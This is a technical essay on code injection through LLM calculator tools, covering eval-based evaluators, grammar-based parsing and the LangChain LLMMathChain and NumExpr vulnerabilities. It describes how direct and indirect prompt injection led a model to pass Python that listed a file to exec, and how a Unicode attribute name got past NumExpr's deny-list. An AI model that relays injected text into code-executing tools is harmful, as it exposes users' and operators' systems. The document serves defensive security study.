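# Type confusion in LLM tool use: when an argument of the expected type carries executable code

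## How a request in plain language becomes a tool argument

A large language model by itself only produces text, so developers connect it to tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a calculator, a weather service or a database search. A program runs a tool when the model outputs a call to it. In texts from 2023, tools are usually called plugins. The model has to supply a value, called the tool argument, for each of the tool's parameters. A calculator typically takes one argument, a string (a sequence of characters) that the developer has described as a mathematical expression.

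In tool use, type confusion occurs when a program accepts a string argument because it is a string, or because it looks like mathematics, and then passes it to an evaluator, the component that computes the result, which runs it as code. If the developer has used Python's general-purpose `eval`, the evaluator will compute 2 + 2, but it will also open a file or start another program if the string contains a call that does so. At worst, this allows remote code execution, in which an outsider runs code of their choice on the machine.

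### The tool call, step by step

The developer begins with a definition of the tool. In Anthropic's interface it has a name, a plain-text description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema for the inputs, written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. A calculator's definition might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "calculate",
  "description": "Evaluates a math expression and returns the result.",
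  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "expression": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "A math expression, for example 2 + 2"
      }
    },
    "required": ["expression"]
  }
}
```

Some libraries automate part of this work. Datasette's *Tools* documents one in which every tool is a Python function, and the function's docstring, which explains it to human readers, becomes the description that the model receives.

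Suppose a user types "What is 15% of 240?" The application sends the question to the model together with the list of tools. The model can answer directly or request a tool, and here it chooses `calculate`. It then converts the question into the tool's argument, `0.15*240`. This step is called argument extraction.

In that step, the model translates the question. The characters "0.15" do not appear in the question, and a literal copy would have given the wrong answer, because in Python `15 % 240` means the remainder when 15 is divided by 240, which is 15. The model produces the right string the same way it produces any other text. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), written for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, explains that a language model uses probability distributions learned in training to predict which character or word comes next, and that its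 output may be prose, a table or program code. This prediction makes a well-formed expression likely, but it does not derive the string from the rules of arithmetic notation.

At this point the model outputs a request containing the tool's name and the arguments `{"expression": "0.15*240"}`. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The application's code, or for some tools the provider's servers, carries out the operation.

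The application first has to extract the argument from the JSON. According to the study notes *OpenAI Functions Calling*, OpenAI's Chat Completions interface delivers the arguments as one piece of JSON text that the developer's code must parse. Anthropic's *Tool use (function calling)* describes an object with named fields, from which the application takes the tool's name and input. Either way, the program ends up with an eight-character string. A JSON parser checks the quotation marks and brackets around the string, but not whether its contents are arithmetic.

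The program then calls the function with that string, the function passes it to the evaluator, and the evaluator returns 36.0. In the flow that OpenAI's *Function calling* describes, the application sends this output back to the model with the tool definition, the original prompt and the model's own call, and the model writes the final answer for the user. The sequence can repeat, so one tool's output may supply material for the next tool's argument.

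Suppose the user asks the same calculator to work out `open('notes.txt').read()`, a Python expression that opens a file and returns its contents. If the model copies it into the argument, the request becomes `{"expression": "open('notes.txt').read()"}`. The JSON is valid, the required parameter is present and its value is a string, so the program extracts it and calls the function as before. The processing is the same until the string reaches the evaluator. If the evaluator is `eval`, it returns the text of the file, which the application sends to the model as the result of a calculation.

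### `eval` and `exec`

Python's `eval` takes a string, evaluates it as a single Python expression and returns the result. The expression may contain function calls, which run with the permissions of the program that called `eval`.

`exec` runs a string of Python statements, such as imports, assignments and loops. It returns no value, so a program that uses it for calculation has to get the answer another way, such as from a variable or printed output.

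The danger is much older than language models. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a numbered catalogue of kinds of software flaw maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, illustrates it in entry *CWE-95* with a short script. The script asks for a comma-separated list of numbers, passes the reply to `eval` and adds up the numbers. If a user types a call that deletes files, `eval` runs it. The repaired script splits the reply at the commas and tries to convert each piece to an integer, which fails if the piece is anything else.

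### Three things called a type

In the calculator's definition, "type" could refer to the argument's data type, its meaning or its grammar. The data type is string. The meaning is "a math expression", which the developer has written in the description in ordinary English. The grammar is the set of rules for which expressions are permitted, for instance numbers joined by `+`, `-`, `*` and `/`, with brackets. A developer may have all three in mind but write down only the first two.

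The three come apart easily, as a handful of possible values for `expression` shows. The fourth column assumes the small grammar just given.

| Value | Is it a JSON string? | Does it read as a math expression? | Does it fit the grammar? | Result with `eval` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `"0.15*240"` | yes | yes | yes | 36.0 |
| `"15% of 240"` | yes | yes | no | syntax error |
| `"round(0.15*240)"` | yes | yes | no | calls `round`, returns 36 |
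| `"open('notes.txt').read()"` | yes | no | no | opens the file, returns its text |
| `36` | no | yes | yes | none, if the program enforces the schema |

An ordinary schema enforces only the second column. It would reject the bare number 36, which is harmless, and accept the call that opens a file. The third row shows one reason developers use `eval`. People want a calculator to handle rounding, square roots and logarithms, and in Python these are function calls, like the one that opens a file.

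In 2024 OpenAI introduced a strict setting which guarantees that generated arguments match the supplied schema, provided the schema keeps to a supported subset of the JSON Schema standard. This prevents missing parameters and numbers where strings belong, but any string satisfies `"type": "string"`. The description adds no constraint, because JSON Schema treats it as a note to the reader. A developer can restrict the string's form by adding a `pattern`, a rule about which characters may appear and in what order, but the calculator above has none. Anthropic does impose such a rule on the tool's *name*, which must consist of 1 to 64 letters, digits, underscores and hyphens.

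Two kinds of check correspond to the last two senses. A semantic check is a judgement that a text means, or looks like, the expected kind of thing. The model makes this judgement when it fills in the parameter, and the description makes it easy for the developer to assume that it has. A structural check is a parser's test that the text can be derived from a stated grammar. Neither check replaces the other. MITRE's advice on input validation gives the example of "boat", which is valid in form because it contains only letters and digits, but has the wrong meaning where the program expects a colour. The calculator has the opposite problem, because its developer stated what the argument should mean but didn't check its form, which is all the evaluator acts on.

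### How hostile text reaches the argument

Prompt injection is an attack in which text reaches a model as data and the model follows it as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the person using the application types the text. In indirect prompt injection, somebody else plants it in material that the model will read while working for the user. Datasette warns about web pages, GitHub issues and email messages. The loop described above makes indirect injection possible even for a calculator. One tool fetches a page, its contents go back to the model, and the model writes the calculator's argument with those contents in its context.

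Who is harmed depends on where the code comes from and where the tool runs. A user who types code into a calculator on a company's server gains the use of the company's machine, while on their own laptop they gain nothing new. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, from the security foundation OWASP, describes this as similar to giving users indirect access to additional functionality, because prompt input can control what the model produces. With indirect injection, the user may also be a victim.

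In the direct case, the user does not have to trick the model. If the user asks for a string to be evaluated with a calculator tool and the model passes the string along, the model has done what the user asked without overriding anyone's instructions. A defence that checks only for attempts to subvert the model could miss such a request.

### Where the name comes from, and whether it is needed

The phrase "type confusion" appears in this sense in *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, an undated section of an online handbook for AI red teams, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. The handbook defines it as a plugin accepting an expected data type, "like a math expression", without validating that the input matches. In the handbook's invented example, a user asks for the "calculation" of a Python call that runs an operating-system command. The model extracts the call as the expression, and the plugin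 passes it to `eval`. The definition is loose because a math expression is not a data type in JSON or Python. Treating it as one is similar to the plugin's mistake of assuming that an input of the expected type is a math expression. It is unclear whether the handbook coined this use of the phrase or took it from elsewhere.

Security engineers already use "type confusion" to mean something else. MITRE's *CWE-843* defines it as setting up a resource, such as a variable or a pointer, as one type and later accessing it as an incompatible type. In its main example, a C program uses one memory location to hold either the address of a name or a numeric ID. The program stores the address of the text "Hello World" there, overwrites it with a number, and then reads the location as an address again. The number happens to be one higher than the old address, so the program prints "ello World". An attacker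 who controlled the number could point the program at memory of their choosing, which can lead to a crash or code execution.

MITRE's entry on type confusion covers applications in any language, not just C, that can interpret the same variable in more than one way. It includes a PHP script that fails when it receives an array in place of a number. The calculator's problem is similar, but its argument is a string from start to finish. `eval` takes a string and gets one. This breaks no rule of the language, and neither a memory-safe language nor a type checker would reject the argument.

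This could be called ordinary code injection, and much of MITRE's catalogue supports that view. *CWE-94* defines code injection as building code from externally influenced input without neutralising elements that could change the code's syntax or behaviour. It lists a maths component in a language-model framework that fed a generated expression to `exec`, which fits LangChain's calculator. Eval injection, CWE-95, is the narrower case where the input goes to a function such as `eval`. That entry dates from 2006, and its script with the list of numbers has the same structure as the calculator, but without the model.

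MITRE's *CWE-1426*, a 2024 entry on unvalidated output from generative AI, directs analysts to CWE-94 when a product feeds model output straight into a component that executes code. It also notes that many flaws reported as prompt injection look like typical injection attacks, with "the only difference" being that the input comes from the model. It compares them to second-order SQL injection, where hostile text is stored in a database and later reaches a query.

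"Type confusion" here means the failure just before code injection occurs at the evaluator. A developer who would never pass web form input to `eval` may pass it a tool argument, because the argument's schema, description and perhaps guarantee of conformity look like validation. The closest support for this usage in MITRE's catalogue is *CWE-1287*, which covers input that a program expects to be of a certain type but does not properly check. The entry includes types that an application infers for itself without using those of the programming language, and "a math expression" is such a type. One of its recorded examples is an SQL injection through an ID that was supposed to be numeric.

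This reply explains why the mistake is easy to make, but it does not establish a new kind of flaw. MITRE even has an entry for the missing grammar check, *CWE-1286*, which covers programs that fail to check whether input follows the required syntax. The two descriptions are compatible, since the catalogue can record one flaw as a chain of weaknesses. MITRE's entry for eval injection (CWE-95) includes a case in which a backslash followed by a newline bypasses validation and leads to the injection. The calculator would be a similar chain, in which a missing syntax check leads to eval injection, and "type confusion" is a short name for the first link.

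## The formal argument: why a declared type does not limit what a string can do

A missing syntax check matters because an evaluator can run many more strings than a calculator's designer intended. Three sets of strings and a few lines of grammar are enough to show this.

### Three sets of strings

A string that a model could write into the calculator's argument is *intended* if the designer wants the calculator to work it out, *accepted* if it passes every check between the model's output and the evaluator, and *runnable* if the evaluator can interpret it.

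The design is safe only if every accepted string is intended and the evaluator gives it the intended meaning. The string `15% of 240` breaks this rule harmlessly, because `eval` only raises a syntax error. A developer could therefore adopt a weaker rule that only strings that are both accepted and runnable must be intended. But this rule depends on the evaluator not changing. For example, Python 3.8 added an operator that assigns a value inside an expression, so some strings that were syntax errors in earlier versions can now run.

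The part about meaning is easy to overlook. A designer may expect `2^3` to give 8, but in Python `^` is bitwise XOR for integers, so the result is 1.

The calculator's schema accepts every string, so the calculator will run anything its evaluator can run. Python's *Full Grammar specification* has a separate starting rule for `eval` that accepts any expression. Python expressions include function calls, anonymous functions and list comprehensions, which are a form of loop.

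The model affects only how often each string turns up. Suppose it writes something other than arithmetic for one ordinary request in 10,000. Over 10,000 independent ordinary requests, the chance of at least one such string is about 63%. An attacker is a larger problem because they choose the request, and a model that fails on one ordinary request in 10,000 can still fail every time on a particular wording.

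### A grammar for arithmetic

A structural check needs a written grammar. The one below covers numbers, the four basic operations and brackets. Each line lists what may replace the symbol on its left, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and the characters in quotation marks are the ones that appear in the finished text.

```
expr   ::= term   | expr "+" term   | expr "-" term
term   ::= factor | term "*" factor | term "/" factor
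factor ::= number | "(" expr ")"
number ::= digits | digits "." digits
digits ::= digit  | digits digit
digit  ::= "0" | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" | "6" | "7" | "8" | "9"
```

A text fits the grammar if somebody can start from `expr` and reach the text by replacing one symbol at a time. For `2*(3+4)` the replacements run as follows, with the small steps from `factor` down to a single digit taken together:

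```
expr
term
term * factor
factor * factor
2 * factor
2 * ( expr )
2 * ( expr + term )
2 * ( term + term )
2 * ( factor + term )
2 * ( 3 + term )
2 * ( 3 + factor )
2 * ( 3 + 4 )
```

The derivation also determines the text's structure, which a parser records as a syntax tree. Here the top of the tree is a multiplication, with 2 on one side and the addition of 3 and 4 on the other, so the value is 14.

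The parser rejects `2+len('abc')`, which Python evaluates to 5 by calling a function that measures a text's length. After the plus sign the grammar requires a `term`, and every `term` begins with a digit or an opening bracket, so the parser stops at the third character, the letter `l`. It stops at the first character of `open('notes.txt').read()`, which calls a function that opens a file. It also rejects attribute access, which in Python means writing a dot and a name to get something that belongs to an object. In `(2).real`, the parser accepts the first three characters, but only an operator or the end of the text can follow the closing bracket, so it stops at the dot.

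The grammar excludes `open` and `len` without a list of dangerous names, because none of its rules produces a letter. If users need square roots, the developer can add the alternative `"sqrt" "(" expr ")"` to the line for `factor`. The grammar then accepts `sqrt(16)` but still rejects `open(16)` at the `o`, because the new alternative allows only calls to `sqrt`.

Reusing Python's own arithmetic rules would not have the same effect. In an older version of Python's published grammar, `arith_expr` leads to `term`, then `factor`, then `power`, and then to an "atom" followed by any number of "trailers". An atom can be a name, and a trailer can be a call or an attribute. The call that opens the file is therefore a well-formed `arith_expr`, although it contains no arithmetic.

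### Two definitions of injection

Web security had the same problem long before language models had calculator tools, and researchers there tried to define exactly when input becomes code. In *Abstract Code Injection*, Buro and Mastroeni point to several approaches for preventing code injection but only a few that address the harder problem of defining it.

In *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, Su and Wassermann (2006) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of command injection attacks. Their example is an online shop with a page that lists a customer's stored credit cards of one type. The program builds a database query by joining fixed text to two inputs, a name and a card-type number, to form a condition such as `uname='John' AND cardtype=2`. If somebody enters `2 OR 1=1` as the card type, the condition holds for every row and the page shows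 every card number in the database. The program neutralises quotation marks in the input, but this input has none.

In the syntax tree of the finished query, one node covers exactly the input `2`, but no node covers exactly `2 OR 1=1`, because the `2` belongs to the comparison `cardtype=2` and the `OR` joins that comparison to `1=1`. Su and Wassermann therefore have the developer choose which grammar symbols input may supply, such as numbers and names. A query is an attack if it parses but contains an input that no node with a permitted symbol covers exactly.

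They also built a checker, SQLCheck, which puts markers around each input and then parses the query with a grammar that allows markers only around permitted symbols. They proved that it passes a query exactly when the query is grammatical and is not an attack under their definition. In tests on five web applications, each in two programming languages, it stopped all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate queries in both languages. The attack strings came from another research group and were not written to defeat SQLCheck, so the tests are stronger evidence for the quality of the program than for the definition.

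SQLCheck's markers were random four-letter strings. Su and Wassermann estimated the chance of a user typing one by accident at about 0.00005 per session, but acknowledged that an attacker could find the markers by trying every combination. Similarly, a model that usually writes arithmetic may still write something else when an attacker influences its input.

Ray and Ligatti (2012), in *Defining Code-injection Attacks*, argued that the position of the input in the tree is the wrong thing to test. The input `exit()` fills a single node, a function call, so SQLCheck passes it in a condition such as `pin=exit()` unless the developer has left function calls off the permitted list. Ray and Ligatti doubted that a developer would know which symbols to leave off. The test also raises false alarms. When a program joins a file name `f` and an extension `e` into the text `'f.e'`, SQLCheck reports an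 attack because neither input makes up a complete unit of the grammar.

Their own definition of code injection relies on closed values, which are terms that need no further evaluation and contain no variables still to be looked up, such as `7`, `'John'` or `TRUE`. Any symbol in a program that is not part of a closed value is code. A code injection occurs when the finished program uses at least one symbol from untrusted input as code. Under this definition, `exit()` is an injection but the file name is not. A bare variable name is also an injection because the evaluator has to replace it with its value.

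Ray and Ligatti treat a wrong data type as separate from code injection. If an outsider supplies `TRUE` where the database expects a text password, the query may fail with a type error, but the outsider has not injected any code. The calculator has the opposite problem, since its argument has the right data type but is code.

They also proved, to their surprise, that in a simplified version of SQL, an outsider can always find an input that injects code into a program that always copies some untrusted input into its query without looking at it. This holds whatever fixed text the developer has put around the input, as long as the program can produce a valid query at all.

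### Applying the definitions to a calculator

Both definitions suit programs in which the developer writes most of the text and outsiders fill in the gaps. But a calculator's argument is the whole program, and its users are supposed to write operators.

Under Su and Wassermann's definition, the top node of the tree always covers exactly the input, so whether an argument counts as an attack depends on which symbols the developer permits. If the developer permits Python's symbol for a whole expression, every argument that parses is legitimate, including the one that opens a file. If the developer permits only numbers, `2*(3+4)` counts as an attack. No choice in between works with Python's grammar, because every symbol that can cover a sum or a product can also cover a lone function call. In their tests, Su and Wassermann permitted literals, names and arithmetic expressions, but the grammar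 determines what an "arithmetic expression" includes. A developer can get the right answers by giving the small grammar above its own symbol and permitting only that symbol.

Ray and Ligatti's definition needs no such choice, and it counts every useful calculation as an injection, because the `*` and the `+` in `2*(3+4)` are code. They accept this kind of result, which also occurs in programs that are meant to pass on code. A translator between programming languages copies the plus sign in `x+y` into its output, and phpMyAdmin, a remote database management tool, is designed to pass on its users' queries. They consider it subjective whether an injection is malicious, so they think a definition should not depend on what the programmer intended.

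The table sets the definitions beside the small grammar for four arguments that `eval` can run.

| Argument | Input must be one permitted unit; whole expressions permitted | Input must be one permitted unit; only numbers permitted | Input may supply only closed values | Small grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `14` | no attack | no attack | no injection | fits |
| `2*(3+4)` | no attack | attack | injection | fits |
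| `'hello'` | no attack | attack | no injection | does not fit |
| `open('notes.txt').read()` | no attack | attack | injection | does not fit |

None of the definitions in the three middle columns separates permitted code from forbidden code where the designer wants. This is not a serious flaw, because the definitions identify where outsiders can supply code, and in a calculator they can do so everywhere. Which code outsiders may supply is a product decision that someone has to write down.

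One of Ray and Ligatti's examples resembles the calculator. A program accepts any input that matches the pattern `Math.*`, appends `()` and outputs the result as code. The pattern is presumably meant to match the names of mathematical functions, but it also matches `Math.pi+exit`, which the program turns into `Math.pi+exit()`.

The word "injected" is also difficult to apply to a language model's output. In its strict form, the 2012 definition covers only symbols that a program copies from its input. It does not cover a program that converts the input `exit` to capitals and outputs `EXIT()`. For such cases, Ray and Ligatti describe a broader form, in which anything computed from untrusted input is also untrusted. A model computes its output even when the characters match those in the request, so the strict form might never apply to a tool argument. The broader form applies to all tool arguments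 and is the sensible one here, because the evaluator will run the same characters whether the model copied or composed them.

### Language-theoretic security

Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, extend the argument from injection to any program that takes input. They argue that a program's valid inputs form a formal language, a set of strings that a grammar can define, and that the program should use a proper parser to check that an input belongs to that language before doing anything else with it. They observe that shells, databases and JavaScript's `eval` can perform almost any computation, while developers intend to use only a very limited part of this ability. An SQL injection is a query that is valid for the database on its own but invalid for the database's role in the application. In the three-set model, such a query is accepted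 and runnable but not intended.

Their remedy is to cut the grammar down. Dejector, a tool from 2005, starts with a collection of known-good queries and removes from the database's grammar every rule that these queries do not need. Applied to Python's grammar with examples of arithmetic, the same procedure would leave something close to the small grammar above.

A check also has to be powerful enough for the language it tests. Regular expressions, which the `pattern` setting in a JSON schema uses, cannot match brackets nested to any depth. Sassaman and colleagues criticise several SQL filters for this limitation. The developers of one filter had written that they did not find such nested constructions in practice, but Sassaman's group then found four in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

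For the calculator, a pattern that permits only digits, decimal points, parentheses and the signs `+ - * /` is a great improvement because it excludes names. It still accepts `((2+3`, which merely causes an error. It also accepts `7//2` and `2**3`. Python treats `//` as division rounded down and `**` as exponentiation, so a developer who meant to permit four operations has permitted six.

The report also argues that an input language should be no more powerful than its task requires, because computing power is a privilege and an attacker can use whatever the developer grants. This principle bears on the choice between a small grammar and a filter in front of `eval`. Checking whether a text is arithmetic takes time proportional to its length, but no algorithm can decide in general whether an arbitrary program is harmless, for the same reason that none can decide whether an arbitrary program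 will ever stop. A filter can refuse everything it cannot show to be harmless, but it is then enforcing a small language, which its developer might as well define explicitly.

Sassaman and colleagues add that when two components read the same text, their parsers have to agree. They describe an attack on the certificates used to verify websites' identities. An attacker could request a certificate for a name made up of `www.paypal.com`, an invisible null character and `.badguy.com`. The issuing authority read the whole name and treated it as an address under `badguy.com`, which the attacker owned. Some browsers stopped reading at the null character, so they accepted the certificate as PayPal's.

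A mild form of this can occur in the calculator. The small grammar accepts `010`, which most people would read as ten. Python 2 read the leading zero as marking a base-eight number and returned 8, while Python 3 reports a syntax error. Here the worst result is a wrong answer. A larger grammar that includes quoted text or names leaves more room for dangerous disagreements. No general method can decide whether two sufficiently complex grammars describe the same language.

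### Parse, don't validate

A program with only one parser avoids the problem of making two agree. The programmer Alexis King states the corresponding design rule in the title of a blog post about Haskell, *Parse, don't validate* (2019). King compares two functions that stop with an error if a list is empty. If the list has elements, the validating function returns nothing, and the rest of the program continues with an ordinary list. The parsing function returns a value of a new type, a non-empty list, which later functions can require so that they can rely on the list having elements.

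For a calculator the two designs look like this:

```
validate:  text -> ok or error       then eval(text)
parse:     text -> tree or error     then compute(tree)

tree  =  Number(value)
      |  Operation(sign, tree, tree)      sign is one of + - * /
```

With validation, `eval` receives the original string after the check and parses it again under Python's grammar. Safety then depends on the two parsers agreeing, and on nobody later deleting the check or adding code that bypasses it. With parsing, `compute` receives a tree of numbers and operations instead of a string, and the tree has no node type for a call or an attribute. As long as `compute` only does arithmetic, a mistake in the parser could produce a wrong number but could not open a file.

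Wrapping the string in a class named `MathExpression` guarantees no more than the schema's description did if the class accepts any string. King allows a wrapper where a more exact data structure is impractical, provided that the only way to create the wrapper is through the check. This would ensure that the string had been checked, but the evaluator would still parse the text again.

King also wants parsing to finish before execution begins, because a program that mixes the two can act on the valid part of an input before it reaches the invalid part. For example, a calculator that checks each function name only when it is about to call it might evaluate the left half of a sum, including any side effects, and then reject the right half.

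However, users can calculate only what somebody has written rules for. Each new function needs a rule and a line in `compute`, whereas `eval` supports rounding without any extra code.

### What a grammar cannot settle

A string can fit the grammar and still be the wrong calculation. If the model writes `0.51*240` when the user asked for 15% of 240, the parser accepts it, just as it accepts `1/0`, which has no value. Sassaman and colleagues draw the same distinction for network protocols, where an input must be grammatical and then also lead to a valid step in the program's logic.

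Cost is another matter that the grammar leaves open. With whole numbers and only addition, subtraction and multiplication, results stay in proportion to the text, because a product never has more digits than its factors have together. But people expect a calculator to handle powers, and a small change to the grammar provides them:

```
term   ::= power  | term "*" power | term "/" power
power  ::= factor | factor "**" power
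```

`9**9**9` is now valid arithmetic. The rule groups powers from the right, as Python does, so the expression means 9 to the power of `9**9`, or 9 to the power of 387,420,489. The result has about 370 million digits and takes up roughly 150 megabytes in binary form. If the grammar grouped from the left, the same seven characters would mean 9 to the power of 81, which has 78 digits. Adding one more `**9` to the right-grouped version gives a number that no computer could store, because its digit count is itself a number with about 370 million digits.

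Limiting the argument's length does little, because `9**9**9` is only seven characters long. Since `a**b` has about b × log₁₀(a) digits, the program can instead estimate the size of a power before computing it and refuse anything above a fixed bound. Or it can run the calculation in a separate process and stop that process if it exceeds a time or memory limit. A bound on size has to apply to every operation in the expression, because `9**9**9-9**9**9` involves huge powers even though its final result is 0.

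## Case reports: LangChain's calculator and its first repair

LangChain is an open-source library for building applications on language models. Its early versions included a calculator, LLMMathChain, that had no grammar to restrict its input and no limit on what it would run. LangChain replaced the vulnerable code in 2023 and has since deprecated the whole component. But the first repair repeated the original mistake in a less visible form, as the public code shows.

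### From a maths question to a Python program

In LangChain, a chain puts a user's input into a prompt, sends it to the model and uses the model's output to trigger a further action. LLMMathChain let people ask mathematical questions in ordinary language. *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, a post by NVIDIA's AI red team, gives the example of asking for the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers.

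Only the chain's prompt template, a fixed text ending with a gap for the user's question, specified what the model should return; there was no JSON schema. A copy of the template is on Hugging Face. In it, LangChain's developers told the model that it tended to make up wrong answers, and added, "So we hooked you up to a Python 3 kernel". For a hard calculation, the model was to write Python code that printed what it needed to know. The template gave one worked example, `print(37593 * 67)`.

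Old documentation from LangChain shows a harmless run. The user asks for 13 raised to the power .3432, and the model writes:

```python
import math
print(math.pow(13, .3432))
```

The chain ran these two lines and returned 2.4116004626599237. Because the `import` line is a statement, the chain needed `exec`, which returns no value, so the code had to print its answer. According to Vulners, a database of software flaws, the function that processed the model's reply called `exec`.

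In an earlier experiment, a social-media user called goodside also had GPT-3 write code for calculations, but copied the code into Python and the results back by hand, so the code could be read before it ran. The chain ran the code automatically, without adding another check.

LLMMathChain's developers asked for Python and got it, so this is not a pure case of type confusion. However, they assumed without checking that the Python would do the user's maths.

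### The expected and the actual trust boundary

A trust boundary separates the parts of a system whose data a program can rely on from the parts whose data it has to check. According to NVIDIA's analysis, the chain's design treated the model as trusted, but in practice the boundary lay between the model and the evaluator, where the chain checked nothing. The design relied on the template to make the model write only code relevant to maths problems. However, a user who could write part of the prompt could control the model's output.

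NVIDIA's team tested this with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. Instead of a maths question, they gave the chain some Python code and told it to repeat the code. The model did so, and the chain ran the code, which listed the contents of a file. According to NVIDIA, nearly any other Python code would have run as well. The team thought that other models would probably need slightly different wording. NVIDIA does not report how many attempts the team made, so the success rate is unknown.

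The team found the same pattern in two more LangChain chains, one that fetched web addresses and one that wrote database queries, so its advice covers tools in general. Developers should treat all model output as potentially malicious, and as controlled by anyone who could put text into the prompt. Each call to an outside service should run with the lowest privileges held by any of those contributors. For example, if the prompt includes a stranger's web page, the next tool call should be able to do no more than the stranger could.

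NVIDIA also recommends sanitising the output and parameterising the calls. Parameterising a call means fixing its form in the program and letting the model supply only values, such as the name of one of four operations and two numbers. This requirement is specific enough for a program to enforce. "Sanitising" is much vaguer, and a developer can believe they have done it after adding an incomplete filter. Harang (2024), in *Practical LLM Security*, a talk based on NVIDIA's experience, gives more useful advice, which is to design the components that receive model output as if they were exposed directly to the internet.

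### Reports, dates and version numbers

LangChain received the first public report on 30 January 2023, through a GitHub issue, and two more on 13 and 17 February. NVIDIA was one of several parties that found the flaw independently. At the end of March, NVIDIA requested a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, because the flaw was severe and LangChain had not promptly mitigated it.

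MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) followed on 5 April. Its severity score is 9.8 out of 10 because the attack works over a network, needs no account or action by anyone else, and can expose, alter or disable everything the program has access to. The score applies to a system that lets strangers use the chain, and does not measure how common such systems were. In 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added to the record that the attack could be automated, and entered "none" under exploitation. That entry is weak evidence that nobody used the flaw, since victims do not always notice or report attacks.

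Sources disagree about which versions were safe. MITRE lists LangChain as affected through version 0.0.131, while NVIDIA describes the exploit it found as fixed as of 0.0.141. GCVE's *PYSEC-2023-18* (2023), a copy of an advisory for Python packages, gives 0.0.132 as the fixed version. Whoever wrote that advisory may have inferred the number from MITRE's "through 0.0.131". If NVIDIA is right, a developer who relied on the advisory could have run any of nine vulnerable versions, 0.0.132 to 0.0.140, thinking it was fixed.

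Some sources made the opposite error and described the flaw as unfixed after it had been repaired. In May 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) still stated that no solution was available. In *Impact of remote-code execution vulnerability in LangChain* (2023), a developer who depended on the library wrote in July 2023 that the flaw had been known since April "with no official mitigation". This was about three months after the CVE and several releases after the repair that NVIDIA describes.

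Records for other parts of LangChain were unreliable too. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes how the firm Include Security reviewed a LangChain component that ran generated code on tables of data. The public record recommended upgrading, but the reviewers found that LangChain's developers had only moved the code to an experimental directory, where it was still exploitable.

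### The move to NumExpr

The first proposed patch for the calculator used `eval`. This stopped some of the reported attacks, presumably those that used statements such as imports. But Include Security called it "almost as bad as the initial problem" because a single expression can still run operating-system commands. Other developers objected at the time that the fix was incomplete, and they discussed containers and other ways to isolate the code.

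LangChain replaced the calculator's Python interpreter with the numerical library NumExpr "to avoid malicious code injection", according to the commit message, which is preserved in a copy of LangChain's *Agent Benchmarking*. The message adds, correctly, that a calculator should permit only mathematical expressions. The developer had tested the change on a small set of maths questions and got the same score as before. This showed that the new calculator still answered ordinary questions, but the test didn't check what else it would accept.

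The new prompt, of which Supermodel Tools has a copy, asks for an expression instead of a program. For the fifth root of 37593, the model writes `37593**(1/5)`. The repaired code from LangChain takes the expression out of the model's reply and passes it on, in essence like this:

```python
numexpr.evaluate(
    expression.strip(),
    global_dict={},                           # restrict access to globals
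    local_dict={"pi": math.pi, "e": math.e},
)
```

NumExpr uses Python's `eval` to read the string before compiling it for its own calculating engine. The library looks safe because its user guide describes fast calculations on arrays of numbers, with a short list of operators and functions that reads much like a grammar. That list covers only what NumExpr can compile.

Given `2*a + 3*b`, it compiles the string as a Python expression, collects the names `a` and `b`, and creates a placeholder object for each. It then evaluates the expression with the placeholders in place of numbers. Multiplying a placeholder by 2 gives a node that records the multiplication, so at the end NumExpr has a syntax tree without having written a parser. The source code from NumExpr reduces to these steps:

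```python
c = compile(s, '<expr>', 'eval', flags)
# create a placeholder for each name found in c
ex = eval(c, names)
# check that ex is a constant or an expression node
```

NumExpr's last step checks the result and raises an error if it is anything other than a constant or an expression node. But by then Python has already run the string, so the check can't undo anything the string did, such as opening a file or starting a program. This order breaks King's rule that parsing should finish before execution begins.

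LangChain's empty `global_dict` did not help either, because NumExpr never passes that dictionary to `eval`. NumExpr uses it to look up the values of variables after `eval` has finished. Most of a calculator's work involves expressions without variables, such as `37593 * 67`, so Python computes the answer and NumExpr's own engine receives a constant.

The repair made attacks harder. NumExpr replaces plain names with placeholders, so `open('notes.txt').read()` fails when Python tries to call the placeholder for `open`. However, *Warn that evaluate() should not be used on user input* (corgeman, 2023), published on 7 July 2023, contains an expression that started another program by following attributes from an ordinary value into Python's internals.

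The repair rested on the assumption that a library made for numbers would accept only numbers. This was another semantic check, applied to the evaluator's description instead of the argument's. NumExpr's maintainer wrote in the same discussion that many people were using the library to parse user input, a use he thought nobody had intended. Another participant pointed to an open issue on the subject from 2018, so the behaviour was already publicly known when LangChain adopted the library.

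### A filter in front of `eval`

GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) records that, as a result, a remote attacker could run arbitrary code in LangChain 0.0.245 through NumExpr's `evaluate` function. The entry, dated 1 September 2023, has the same score of 9.8 and lists NumExpr 2.8.5 as the fixed version. LangChain itself made NumExpr an optional dependency in version 0.0.308, so only people who installed it could use the calculator.

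Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether the flaw was LangChain's or NumExpr's. One argued that LangChain was the vulnerable program and that NumExpr only exposed what Python exposes. There is a good case for this, since LangChain had set the rule that only arithmetic should run and NumExpr had never promised to enforce it. But NumExpr's documentation had not mentioned `eval`, according to corgeman, and some people did not know that their software used NumExpr. NumExpr's maintainer therefore added a filter and turned it on by default.

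The filter is a deny-list. In the maintainer's commit of 6 August, *Make more difficult sanitize of the expression string before eval* (robbmcleod, 2023), the program strips spaces from a copy of the string and searches the copy for a semicolon, a colon, an opening square bracket, two underscores in a row, or a dot followed by any letter except `i` or `r`. The maintainer allowed those two letters because `.imag` and `.real` are legitimate ways to get the parts of a complex number. If the search finds nothing, `eval` receives the original string.

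The day after the commit, a user showed that an attribute name written with certain unusual Unicode letters got past the filter and still worked, because Python converts those letters to ordinary ones. His example only counted the bits in a number, but it proved that the filter and Python interpreted the same text differently. He suggested allowing `real` and `imag` by name instead of forbidding characters.

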